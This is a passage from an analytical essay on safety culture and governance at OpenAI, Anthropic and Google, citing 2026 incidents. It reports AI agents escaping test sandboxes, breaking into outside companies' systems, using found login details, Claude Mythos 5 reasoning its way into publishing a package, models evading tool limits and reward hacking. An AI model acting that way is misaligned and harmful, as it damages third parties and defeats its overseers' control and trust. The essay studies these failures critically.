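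He thought new rules or laws would not be enough because the problem was cultural. Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'* quotes his description of an approach that begins with "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise". He described his former colleagues as clever and hard-working and didn't accuse them of bad faith, but he wrote that the company was sprinting from one launch to the next. He also called incidents like the Hugging Face attack typical of the industry. Anthropic has disclosed break-ins by its own models during tests.

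Robinson wanted AI companies to run "like nuclear-power plants or busy airports", with layers of redundancy and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake can't lead to disaster (quoted in Financial Express). He said they should bring in safety experts from such industries, and that before building much more capable systems they need new science to ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is looking.

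The comparison fits the July attack well on redundancy. The agents got out through a server that OpenAI had deliberately left within their reach, and for days no alarm behind it stopped them. A well-run nuclear plant doesn't rely on a single barrier, and its operators wouldn't restart it after an unexplained fault just because they had replaced the broken part.

The nuclear comparison fits less well when it comes to prediction. Engineers can calculate a good deal about how a reactor will behave when a pump fails, but nobody can do this for a new AI model. Robinson concedes this in his second request. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote in a line quoted by Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*. His claim that other people know how can only be true of the organisational half of the problem. Nuclear experts know how to run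 a dangerous plant carefully, but not how to make an AI model trustworthy, and careful planning has limits when planners can't predict what they are planning for.

OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring. A spokesperson said the company makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". The spokesperson answered the charge that OpenAI never slows down, but not Robinson's main point that the company finds out when it needs to slow down from things going wrong.

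### The case for learning from release

OpenAI made its fullest argument for iterative deployment in a 2025 post, quoted in Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. The company had once expected AGI to arrive in a sudden jump. In that case, today's models would teach little about the dangerous one, and a developer could only practice for the jump by treating current models with extreme caution, as OpenAI did when it held back its early model GPT-2. It now expects a series of models, each somewhat more useful than the one before. If so, the best way to make the next model safe is to learn from the current one while its failures are still small. Gradual release also gives society time to adapt, whereas a developer that kept its models secret would eventually release a very powerful one it had never tried in the world.

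OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) provides evidence for this view. It describes how OpenAI gave some of its staff access to a model trained for long tasks, and the model failed in ways that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, added monitoring and then restored limited use. It concluded that no fixed set of tests can predict everything a model will do, so a developer also needs to monitor the model closely in use and be able to step in or roll back. Robinson would presumably agree about the limits of tests, but he draws the opposite conclusion from them.

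OpenAI published that post on 20 July, the day it connected its agents with the attack on Hugging Face.

The attack is weaker evidence against iterative deployment than it might seem. The main model was an internal prototype, so a slower launch schedule would not by itself have kept it away from Hugging Face. The hundredfold difference that OpenAI measured could even count in favour of releasing models, since its safeguards for public products were far better than those in its laboratory.

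But the attack weakens two assumptions the argument depends on. The first is that failures stay small because the company controls how many people can use a model. That control does little to limit failures if a model can reach the outside world before the company releases it. The second is that each model is a good guide to the next. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that capabilities had grown faster than the company expected, and that it also had things to improve internally. If a new model surprises its developer, the developer learned less from the previous one than it thought.

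Learning from experience also requires someone to act on it. In May and June, OpenAI's agents broke the rules and staff saw it happen, before anyone outside the company had yet suffered a serious attack. Iterative deployment is supposed to provide early, low-harm failures like these, so by OpenAI's own theory the company should have learned from them then.

Nuclear plants and airlines learn from experience too, so the disagreement is about what a company must establish before it takes the next step. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former adviser on AGI readiness, objected to the 2025 post because he thought it tipped the company towards releasing a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. The November safety cases put the burden of proof on the team that wants to go ahead. On paper, this brings OpenAI much closer to its critics, though how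 close depends on whether anyone ever rejects a safety case for a model the company badly wants to launch.

### Reaction or learning

A company may pause after an accident to be seen doing something, or because it has really changed how it responds to danger. The order of events helps to show which.

| When (2026) | What happened | What OpenAI stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission | Apparently nothing |
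| 27 June | Responders traced scanning of the research network to a cybersecurity test | Nothing |
| 5 July | Responders found that agents controlled an internal server | Cybersecurity tests, until 7 July |
| 19 July | A security alert led to the discovery of the Hugging Face attack | Active runs of the test |
| August | OpenAI investigated the attack and prepared for Astra | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release; its largest planned run |
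| September | A model in training got past its network restrictions | Training and evaluation of its most capable models, for 11 days |
| Late September | GPT-6.1 Astra failed OpenAI's own safety tests | The model's planned release |

Up to August, OpenAI's conduct looks like Hudson's reactive step, where people do a lot after every accident. The weeks before the attack also resemble what the sociologist Diane Vaughan calls normalisation of deviance, because agents broke the rules several times without causing a disaster and the tests continued.

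The events of September fit that pattern less well. In June, OpenAI's staff learned that agents were moving through the network in ways they shouldn't, and let the test continue. In September, the company had a similar warning when a model got past its restrictions, and this time it stopped its most important work, even though there had been no attack on the scale of July's. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence against the pattern, because the company acted on its own test results before the public had the model. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope, which is the same kind of problem that OpenAI's staff had seen in June when they let the test continue.

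There are three reasons for caution. After July, regulators, customers and reporters were watching OpenAI, and a company may behave well only while it is being watched. The September escape happened after the August repairs, so those repairs were incomplete. A pause shows that leaders are willing to stop work once a problem reaches them, but in May and June the problem never reached them.

On balance, OpenAI reacted in July and had started to learn by September, at least about containing its models. It is much less clear whether OpenAI has learned why its own people didn't pass on what they saw. A better test would be how it handles a minor alert that no outsider knows about during a run that is already behind schedule.

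### The evidence on the five questions

No one has reported what happened to the employees who noticed the agents' behaviour in May and June. To its credit, OpenAI didn't publicly blame them, but it hasn't described anyone being thanked or given better support. Robinson criticised the company under his own name, which the old exit agreements could have made very expensive, and OpenAI's reply dealt with safety measures rather than with him. However, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers over the alleged mishandling of sensitive information, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Bot Mutiny summarises. TechCrunch reported no connection between the dismissals and Robinson's departure. OpenAI may have been enforcing an ordinary security rule, but the dismissals could still make remaining staff more nervous about what they share. Mint adds that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety,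 had also left earlier.

Whoever was on call in June had the power to stop work but chose not to. After the attack, OpenAI introduced a 30-minute rule for severe alerts. This makes it easier for a junior employee to stop work, because they can point to the rule instead of justifying an expensive pause.

OpenAI also knew about some of the underlying hazards before the attack. Researchers had described reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well, a decade earlier. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board were among those 198. OpenAI's records also showed that attempts to probe the surrounding systems had increased during a training run that contributed to the main model, but no one looked for this evidence until investigators reviewed the run after the attack.

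After the failure, OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike as well as METR and Redwood, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversaw the review. In Westrum's terms, this was a fairly open inquiry into the models, but OpenAI wrote on 26 August that it was still reviewing how staff respond when a model misbehaves in training or testing.

OpenAI informed outside companies faster than it passed information up to its own leaders. It told the maker of the server software about a flaw on 6 July, the day after responders found the compromised server, and it told Hugging Face within a day of detecting the activity that led back to the attack. But the leaders who ran the response on 5 July didn't know what an internal team had seen almost six weeks earlier, in late May.

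## Anthropic: a company founded on safety under commercial pressure

The seven founders of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, left OpenAI in 2020 and set up the company the following year, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. Dario Amodei is chief executive and his sister Daniela is president. Anthropic has warned that its technology could kill everyone on Earth. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, it was also preparing in October 2026 to go public at an expected valuation of $1.5 trillion.

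### Who controls the company

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its mission of developing AI responsibly. The directors decide how much weight each gets, so this status allows caution but does not require it.

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to influence who sits on its board. The trust has places for five trustees, who gain nothing when the company does well. It holds one special share that lets the trustees elect and remove a majority of the board, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trustees cannot directly dismiss Dario Amodei, so they would have to replace directors and rely on the new board to do it.

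That majority is less secure than it sounds. The board has seven seats, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*. The trust fills three by itself and shareholders fill another three. The trust also nominates the seventh director, but appointing or removing that director requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. If the trustees wanted to hold back a model that the founders wanted to release, and each side had three directors, someone the founders had accepted would cast the deciding vote.

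Daniela Amodei, one of Anthropic's founders, sits on the nominating committee, which helps choose directors. Nasdaq normally requires that committee to be independent, but it exempts a "controlled company". Anthropic counts as one because the trust has power over the board, and therefore over the founders.

The main change in the prospectus for the stock-market listing is the founders' voting power. A new entity, Founder LLC, holds a share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of directors whom the trust doesn't choose. The seven founders decide by majority how to cast those votes, and public investors can't outvote them however many shares they buy.

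This protects Anthropic from shareholders who want faster releases, and Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that it may give up profitable opportunities for the sake of its mission. The same arrangement offers much less protection if the founders want to move too fast. Employees who own shares will also see from the market price what a delay costs them.

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, thinks the trust can hold Anthropic to account on safety only up to a point. OpenAI's board crisis in 2023 suggests another limit, since the directors' legal powers were of little use once most of the staff threatened to leave. Anthropic's trustees would probably need the support of many of the staff too.

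### The dropped pledge to pause

Anthropic published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, before any other developer had one. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". Most readers took this to mean that Anthropic would stop work if its safeguards weren't ready.

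Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. It separated what Anthropic will do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks every developer should do. Anthropic still commits to its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, but security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model is now a recommendation for all developers. The company also began publishing a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and regular risk reports, which must explain why it believes a model's benefits justify its dangers.

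Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still contains promises to delay, but only for "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace the company's research staff or double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic will delay such a model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if every competitor that will soon have such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the risk, and Anthropic can't yet match them. Neither promise covers a close race against a rival with weak safeguards, the situation Anthropic rewrote the policy for. In that case, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing.

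Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Its tests had been much less decisive than it expected. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But those results didn't show that the risk was high either, and laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before they finished. Governments had also moved slowly, and some safeguards for future models might be impossible for one company to build alone. Anthropic argued that if it stopped under these conditions, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

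Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who analysed the new policy for the research organisation GovAI, report another reason. Under the old rules, deciding that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive to avoid that conclusion.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund say they first reacted badly to the update, mainly because they thought it made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They expected that breaking a promise to pause would bring public scrutiny and perhaps regulators, while a report admitting high risk would cause much less trouble. They also noted that some people had lost trust in Anthropic, which had let the public believe the promise was firmer than it was. A footnote in the old policy had allowed the company to lower its safeguards if competitors didn't have similar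 ones.

On balance they came to prefer the new version, because an honest statement of what a company will do is better than a promise it won't keep. They would still have liked firmer commitments that place little burden on the company, such as minimum staffing for safety work or board approval before releasing models above a certain capability.

Their conclusion is reasonable, but it depends on how honestly Anthropic writes its risk reports. If an expensive threshold tempted Anthropic to decide that a model hadn't reached it, the company could be similarly tempted when it writes and approves its own reports. Anthropic's old policy came close to the written rule that INSAG wanted, which put safety ahead of production, but the firmest promises in the new policy depend on what competitors are doing.

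### What insiders say

Mrinank Sharma, who worked on safety at Anthropic, resigned with a public letter in February 2026. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* mentions a safety researcher, evidently Sharma, who left that year to take up poetry and warned that the world was in danger. A warning this broad is hard to use as evidence about one company.

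Jacob Coxon was more specific when he resigned in September. He worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, and wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were both "gambling with our lives". The headline of Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) puts his time at Anthropic at three years, but he spent most of those years at OpenAI. He had been at Anthropic for only four months, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, and left before he had earned any equity.

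Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, but he feared that it would, because people under pressure to race cut corners or skip oversight steps. He had moved from OpenAI because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, and Reporter.gr reports that he found its efforts sincere. His favorable view of the company makes his criticism more credible, though four months there may have been too short to see how it handles its hardest decisions.

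According to Dalmacija Danas' Croatian-language article *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz*, his statement also said that many people at OpenAI hadn't fully grasped what was at stake for civilisation. He thought people at Anthropic had, but that they believed they had to get there first, despite the risk, because nobody else would act responsibly.

The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right about how seriously people there took the danger. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), he believed Anthropic was "trying its best" but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to have one.

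This is an unusual defence of an employer, because Hubinger accepted the facts and disagreed only about whether to stay. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* quotes another of Coxon's complaints, that many executives and senior researchers express fear in private but choose milder words for the press. Hubinger's response partly answers this complaint, since it shows that at least one senior researcher was willing to express that fear in public. Coxon wanted rival developers to agree on a slower pace, and by then some of Anthropic's leaders and many of its employees had signed a letter calling for more coordination on pace.

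### Break-ins during tests

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. An outside partner had built the tests and told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In one test the fictional target had the same name as a real website, which made it harder for the model to tell the exercise from the outside world.

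Bad instructions explain only part of this. Claude Mythos 5 correctly concluded that publishing a software package would be an attack if its environment were real. It then reasoned that it was still in a simulation and published the package. Anthropic calls this motivated reasoning, and also identified the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task as a problem. In a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after the testers deliberately gave it access, so a connection left open by mistake can't be the whole cause.

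Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face attack. The earliest of the three incidents dated from April, and nobody had noticed it for about three months. Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained to Dario Amodei that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Casar (2026) also asked whether Anthropic could now confirm that there had been only three.

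A week later Anthropic announced a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed a set of tests that also had internet access. Staff found that set in August while collecting records for METR. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found nothing else as serious.

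The second search was thorough, but it came about eight months after the first break-in. Anthropic had reviewed only samples of transcripts from most of its high-risk tests, and only after the tests had finished, and nobody had read the transcripts that contained the evidence. OpenAI's staff at least saw agents breaking the rules in May and June, although they let the test continue.

### What Anthropic did before and after

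In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, Anthropic admitted that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It had paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It built a detector that blocks an attempted escape before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments (sets of tasks on which a model practises) for several weeks. Most had resumed by the end of August, but some were still awaiting manual review.

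Anthropic also asked its testing partners to check before every test that the sandbox is sealed, and to make sure the task can be solved. An impossible task makes a model more likely to look for a way around the rules, as OpenAI's agents did on problems that none of its models had solved.

The post also describes how Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. The move was part of an effort that began in early April, more than three months before Anthropic knew about the break-ins. The security team had decided that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences, partly because the Mythos models were valuable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. Security work took priority over other work, including research where necessary. Product teams stopped developing most new features, and each team had to meet strict criteria before it could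 return to its old job.

That is stronger evidence of a proactive culture than anything Anthropic did in August. The company stopped profitable work because of a danger that, as far as it knew, had not yet caused an accident. But the company overlooked tests in this effort, especially those run by outside partners, and three of the four break-ins happened in the month the effort began or later.

Anthropic had also been worrying about reward hacking. In February it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model began writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and adding disclaimer after disclaimer to earn a reward meant for honesty. By spring its engineers were producing new training environments faster than its reviewers could check them. In April it froze all changes to the environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them.

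Anthropic's reviewers sometimes dismissed an automated warning as a false alarm, and the flawed environment stayed in training. OpenAI's on-call staff made a similar mistake on 27 June, when they too easily accepted an innocent explanation for a suspicious test and judged that it could continue.

To find out how much such flaws matter, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments that it knew models could cheat in. In simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems, while the company's released models did nothing as bad. Anthropic suspects that its work in the spring prevented worse incidents. The experiment makes this plausible, but Anthropic designed the simulations, and a model trained only on bad environments is an extreme comparison.

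In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious cases from tests and from the company's own use of Claude. The model had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a fee or an access token to reach data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House.

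Publishing near misses like these lets other developers learn from them too. Anthropic left out the organisations' names and many details, partly at the organisations' request, so outsiders have to rely on its judgement that the cases had minimal impact.

### Does shared fear make people careful?

People at Anthropic believe their product is dangerous, with a conviction that would be strange in most industries. This may make them more careful. A tester at such a company shouldn't have to convince her manager that a warning matters. The discarded training, the April freeze, the reassigned engineers and the search of 481 million transcripts all fit this view.

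These precautions took Anthropic days or weeks of work. Keeping the old pledge could have meant losing its place among the leading developers, and the company withdrew the pledge before it had to choose between them. Anthropic said at the time that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. Its record is therefore good evidence that it will make moderate sacrifices for safety, but almost no evidence of whether it would make very large ones.

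Shared belief may instead make people trust their own judgement too much. Anthropic's case for continuing depends on the claim that the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier than without it. The people who judge that claim work there, and the founders left another developer to start the company. The prospectus calls them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The more frightening the technology seems, the stronger the argument that careful people should build it first, so new evidence of danger may push them to continue. Coxon described this reasoning when he said that people at Anthropic feel they have to do it themselves.

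In its prospectus, Anthropic also describes its culture as one where capability and safety are "mutually reinforcing". They sometimes are, since researchers need capable models to study the dangers of capable models. But a company that assumes they always are may find it hard to recognise when the two conflict.

There is evidence against the charge of overconfidence. People who trusted themselves too much would be unlikely to announce that they have no plan. Anthropic has also called for a lawful and verifiable way for the whole industry to control its pace, which would give Anthropic less say in that decision.

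The break-ins suggest that people who fear a catastrophe can still overlook a partner's network settings. They don't settle the matter, because OpenAI, whose staff Coxon thought were less alert to the stakes, made a similar mistake in the same months. The cause may therefore be the way the whole industry ran such tests.

The first view seems right about how Anthropic builds and checks its models, but the second is more convincing about whether it should be building them this fast. Staff who disagree with the company on that question can do little except leave, as Coxon did. If Anthropic held back a finished model for months while a less careful rival released one, that would be good evidence against the second view.

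### The evidence on the five questions

A senior colleague answered Coxon's criticism publicly and respectfully, which is far from Westrum's "shot" messenger. But Anthropic gave up little by agreeing with him, since he had already left and wasn't asking it to cancel a particular launch. The company has written protections for staff who speak up, but it remains unknown how it treats a junior employee who objects to a release and wants to stay.

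The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer hold most of the power to stop a model, because together they approve each risk report and the plans that follow from it. The board and the trust normally learn of the decision afterwards, but both must approve it if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models already create much of the danger. This exception is sensible, because any developer in a race could make that argument. The trust can also order an outside review of a risk report, but it is only consulted when the company changes the policy itself. The members of the board's safety and risk committee are the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official.

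On known hazards, Anthropic's record before July was better than OpenAI's, with one large exception. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company introduced filters against biological weapons in May 2025, but didn't run them on conversations between its models and contractors for the next eleven months. Anthropic disclosed this in its August risk report. It may not have broken its policy, which since 2024 had allowed access controls and monitoring instead for sufficiently trusted users. But nearly a year is a long time to leave a gap in the protection the company describes as its main success.

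After the break-ins, Anthropic looked for the same fault elsewhere, which Westrum would call a global fix, and arranged an independent review by METR. Anthropic also admitted that its checks before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It added a test with a misconfigured environment and no permitted solution, to see whether a model would break the rules to succeed.

Anthropic told the public about the first three incidents a week after it started looking, and notified the organisations affected. It gave Congress less information. Casar wrote that the company had withheld the logs he asked for and had not said how often its internal models had acted outside their permitted environment, or when staff must tell their leaders about an incident. A rule change in July narrowed staff access to the full risk reports. Anthropic had promised them to all staff with regular clearance,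 but now promises them to at least 200 people and gives the rest a lightly redacted version. It cited the sensitivity of some material and the company's growth.

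## Google, Meta and xAI

Much of what outsiders know about OpenAI and Anthropic comes from sworn testimony, named insiders and the companies' own long incident reports. Outsiders have less inside information about Google, Meta and xAI. Several researchers made detailed complaints when they left Google. But for Meta and xAI, most of the evidence is published policy, executives' statements and news of departures, so judgements about them have to be more tentative.

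### Timnit Gebru and the review of research

Timnit Gebru co-led Google's Ethical AI team until December 2020. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper she co-wrote, argued that ever larger language models use a great deal of energy, absorb prejudices from unchecked text, and mislead readers who mistake fluent writing for understanding. Google's managers told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google's employees. She asked who had objected and why, and wrote that if Google would not tell her, she would agree on a date to leave. Google replied that it accepted her resignation immediately, though Gebru says it fired her. Google also objected to an email she had sent colleagues criticising the company.

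Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told staff that the authors had submitted the paper a day before the deadline, although reviewers needed two weeks. He also said it left out recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Google's managers had asked for the paper to be withdrawn, although those would be ordinary reasons to ask for a revision. Gebru's colleagues replied that Google often approved papers at short notice. The paper passed a conference's peer review and came out in March 2021.

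The dispute drew attention to the purpose of Google's internal review of papers. Later that December, Reuters reported that Google had added a review for "sensitive topics" and had asked authors in at least three cases not to cast its technology in a negative light. A company has good reasons to check papers for errors and trade secrets, but with this added review, a researcher who found something wrong with a Google product might need approval from people who wanted the product to look good.

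More than 2,000 Google employees signed a protest letter, and the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologised for the distrust the episode had caused. In February 2021 Google dismissed Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader, saying she had broken its security rules by moving confidential files out of the company. Google also promised to change how it reviewed research and handled sensitive departures. These events predate the 2023 merger of Google's two main AI laboratories into Google DeepMind, so they are weak evidence about how Google treats its safety staff now.

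### Who can delay a Gemini model

In 2025 Google DeepMind described two internal safety bodies. Its Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed projects and models. An AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, analysed extreme risks and recommended precautions. Neither description makes clear whether a council can stop a release that executives want, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers couldn't tell either.

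In August 2026, DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis stepped down as its chief executive and became its chair. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations and reports directly to Pichai. Daily Sabah's *DeepMind to be led by Turk as Google shakes up AI division* quotes Pichai as saying Kavukcuoglu is "responsible for all aspects of model development", as well as research and the teams behind the Gemini app. So if a tester asks for more time and the app team objects, the same executive is responsible for both the model and the product, and the tester would have to persuade him or take the dispute to Pichai.

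Hassabis, who in September voiced support for Dario Amodei's call to slow AI development, no longer runs the laboratory day to day. He will advise Kavukcuoglu and the other leaders, according to Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), three engineers said that power was moving from DeepMind's London office to Google's headquarters in California. Google disputed this and said DeepMind would keep separate leadership and autonomy in research.

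Google also planned to move a responsibility team of about 90 people from DeepMind to global affairs, which handles lobbying and public policy, in early September. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reports that some staff feared the team would lose independence and find it harder to identify risks in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* adds that they worried about access.

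One argument for the move is that a team outside DeepMind doesn't answer to the executive who has to ship Gemini, which fits INSAG's view that the people who monitor safety should be independent of the people who run the plant. But global affairs also has reasons to dislike bad news, since its staff have to defend the company to governments. Google argued for the opposite arrangement in 2024. *Building for our AI future* said the company was moving Responsible AI teams from its research division into DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". If that was a good reason then, Google needs to explain what has changed.

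Distance from the people building the model probably matters more for some safety work than for the rest. Rohin Shah, who works on safety at DeepMind, told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that adding a safety feature to Gemini means dealing with hundreds of constraints that affect one another, so one change can have unpredictable effects elsewhere. Engineers who do this need to work with the people building the model. A reviewer who decides whether test results are good enough can work further away, as long as she can still get the results.

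In September 2026, Google initially withheld Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, from the general public because of safety concerns, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). It is unclear who first argued for the restriction, or whether anyone opposed it. Other delays are poor evidence of caution. Gemini 3.5 Pro missed several release dates that summer, but the engineers who spoke to Nolan blamed Google's failure to prioritize coding.

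They also described strong production pressure. One had been working 60-hour weeks for a long time because "it is a race". Google replied that the field was intensely competitive and that some researchers had publicly expressed excitement about their work. Neither account mentions anyone skipping a safety test, but tired people who feel they are behind are less likely to welcome a colleague's request for three more weeks of testing.

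### Late safety documentation

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published the first model card for it 22 days later. Critics said the card gave too little detail about dangerous capabilities. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking the commitments it had made at the 2024 Seoul summit, which included being open about how it tests its models.

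Google responded that the March release was experimental and that it would publish more when the model became generally available. It also said that it had tested the model before release and was keeping its commitments. Testing a model without publishing a report is much better than not testing it, and the delay doesn't prove that Google overlooked a danger.

That defence depended on calling the release "experimental", but within days anyone with a free account could use the model. The public was therefore exposed to whatever risks it carried before outsiders could read about them. A company that has to publish documentation only at general availability can also delay it by labelling the launch something else.

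### The Gemini break-ins

In May 2026 a Gemini model broke into three companies' systems during a test of its hacking abilities (Engadget, *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*). Irregular, an Israeli company that tests AI models for several developers, ran the test and had mistakenly left a route to the internet open. The model's task was to get information from a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. In one run, Gemini guessed a password and entered the real company's service. In two others, it searched for the name online, found other companies' login details in public repositories, and used them.

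Google said that in each case the model stopped once it realised it had entered a real service, so the company didn't regard the incidents as misalignment. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said the model had thought the websites were part of the test, according to TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing*.

If Google's description is right, Gemini behaved better than Claude Mythos 5, which rationalized continuing. The shared name is a good excuse for the first break-in but a weaker one for the other two, because those login details belonged to companies with no part in the exercise. Google has not published the model's reasoning, so outsiders can't check when Gemini identified the companies as real or how much it had done by then.

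According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google also said it had no need to announce the incidents, because they had caused no harm and its safety checks had worked as intended. This account is hard to reconcile with the dates, because the break-ins happened in May and Google says it learned of them from Irregular in late July. For about two months, the only safeguard known to have worked was the model's own decision to stop, and Google didn't know it had been needed.

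Irregular says that the same fault affected several developers and that it notified all of them in late July. The companies also shared a contractor, which makes it unusually fair to compare their responses. Anthropic disclosed its case on 30 July and Meta on 5 August. Google confirmed its case on 18 September, at least seven weeks after Irregular's warning and after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported it.

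In the meantime Google did some of what a careful company would do. It worked with Irregular to change the testing process, and the companies affected were told. A spokesperson said Google had notified the authorities, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. But Google did not give a public account that other developers, and other customers of the same contractor, could have learned from. If companies had to disclose only harmful incidents, nearly all the near misses that Reason wanted people to learn from would stay private.

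### Dissent at Google DeepMind

Alex Turner worked on DeepMind's safety team for more than two years. In early 2026 he tried to stop Google from letting the Pentagon use its models without firm limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. His case is a detailed record of what happened to an objection inside the company, though it concerns a different danger from a model escaping a sandbox.

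In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner describes writing a 25-page proposal with contract terms and ways to oversee them. He sent it to Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff. Some fairly junior employees reviewed it, but the senior staff never replied. A few weeks later Google signed a contract. Turner found out from a group chat, because Google hadn't announced the deal to its employees. In a heading in his longer account, *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner writes that senior managers had insisted Google would not give in.

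This is only Turner's account, and the policy staff may have read his proposal and rejected it for good reasons. But his experience closely matches that of Westrum's neglected messenger. He wasn't punished, and the chief executive passed his message on, but nobody gave him reasons he could dispute.

More than 580 Google employees signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider, and London staff began campaigning for a union in May. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily but offered talks through Acas, the British conciliation service. The contract allows any lawful government purpose but restricts domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist who resigned in October, doubted that Google could enforce these limits. He told the BBC that the company seemed to have no veto over how the Pentagon used its AI,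 according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*. Google says it reviews its government contracts against its AI principles and usage policies.

On 21 October Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London who had also resigned, told the BBC that her contract barred her from criticising Google for the rest of her life. The same day, Kirsch published a similar clause from an agreement he had signed in 2024. Other British employees then checked their contracts, and some found the same wording. Dozens joined a discussion on an internal messaging platform, where several posted an emoji reading "1984".

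On 30 October, nine days after press coverage made the clause public, a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce it against people who leave. Google then said it had removed the lifetime element from contracts for new employees, but existing contracts stayed the same, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. Kirsch says he had raised the clause in a formal disclosure in September, and nothing changed. If so, Google acted only after the press coverage.

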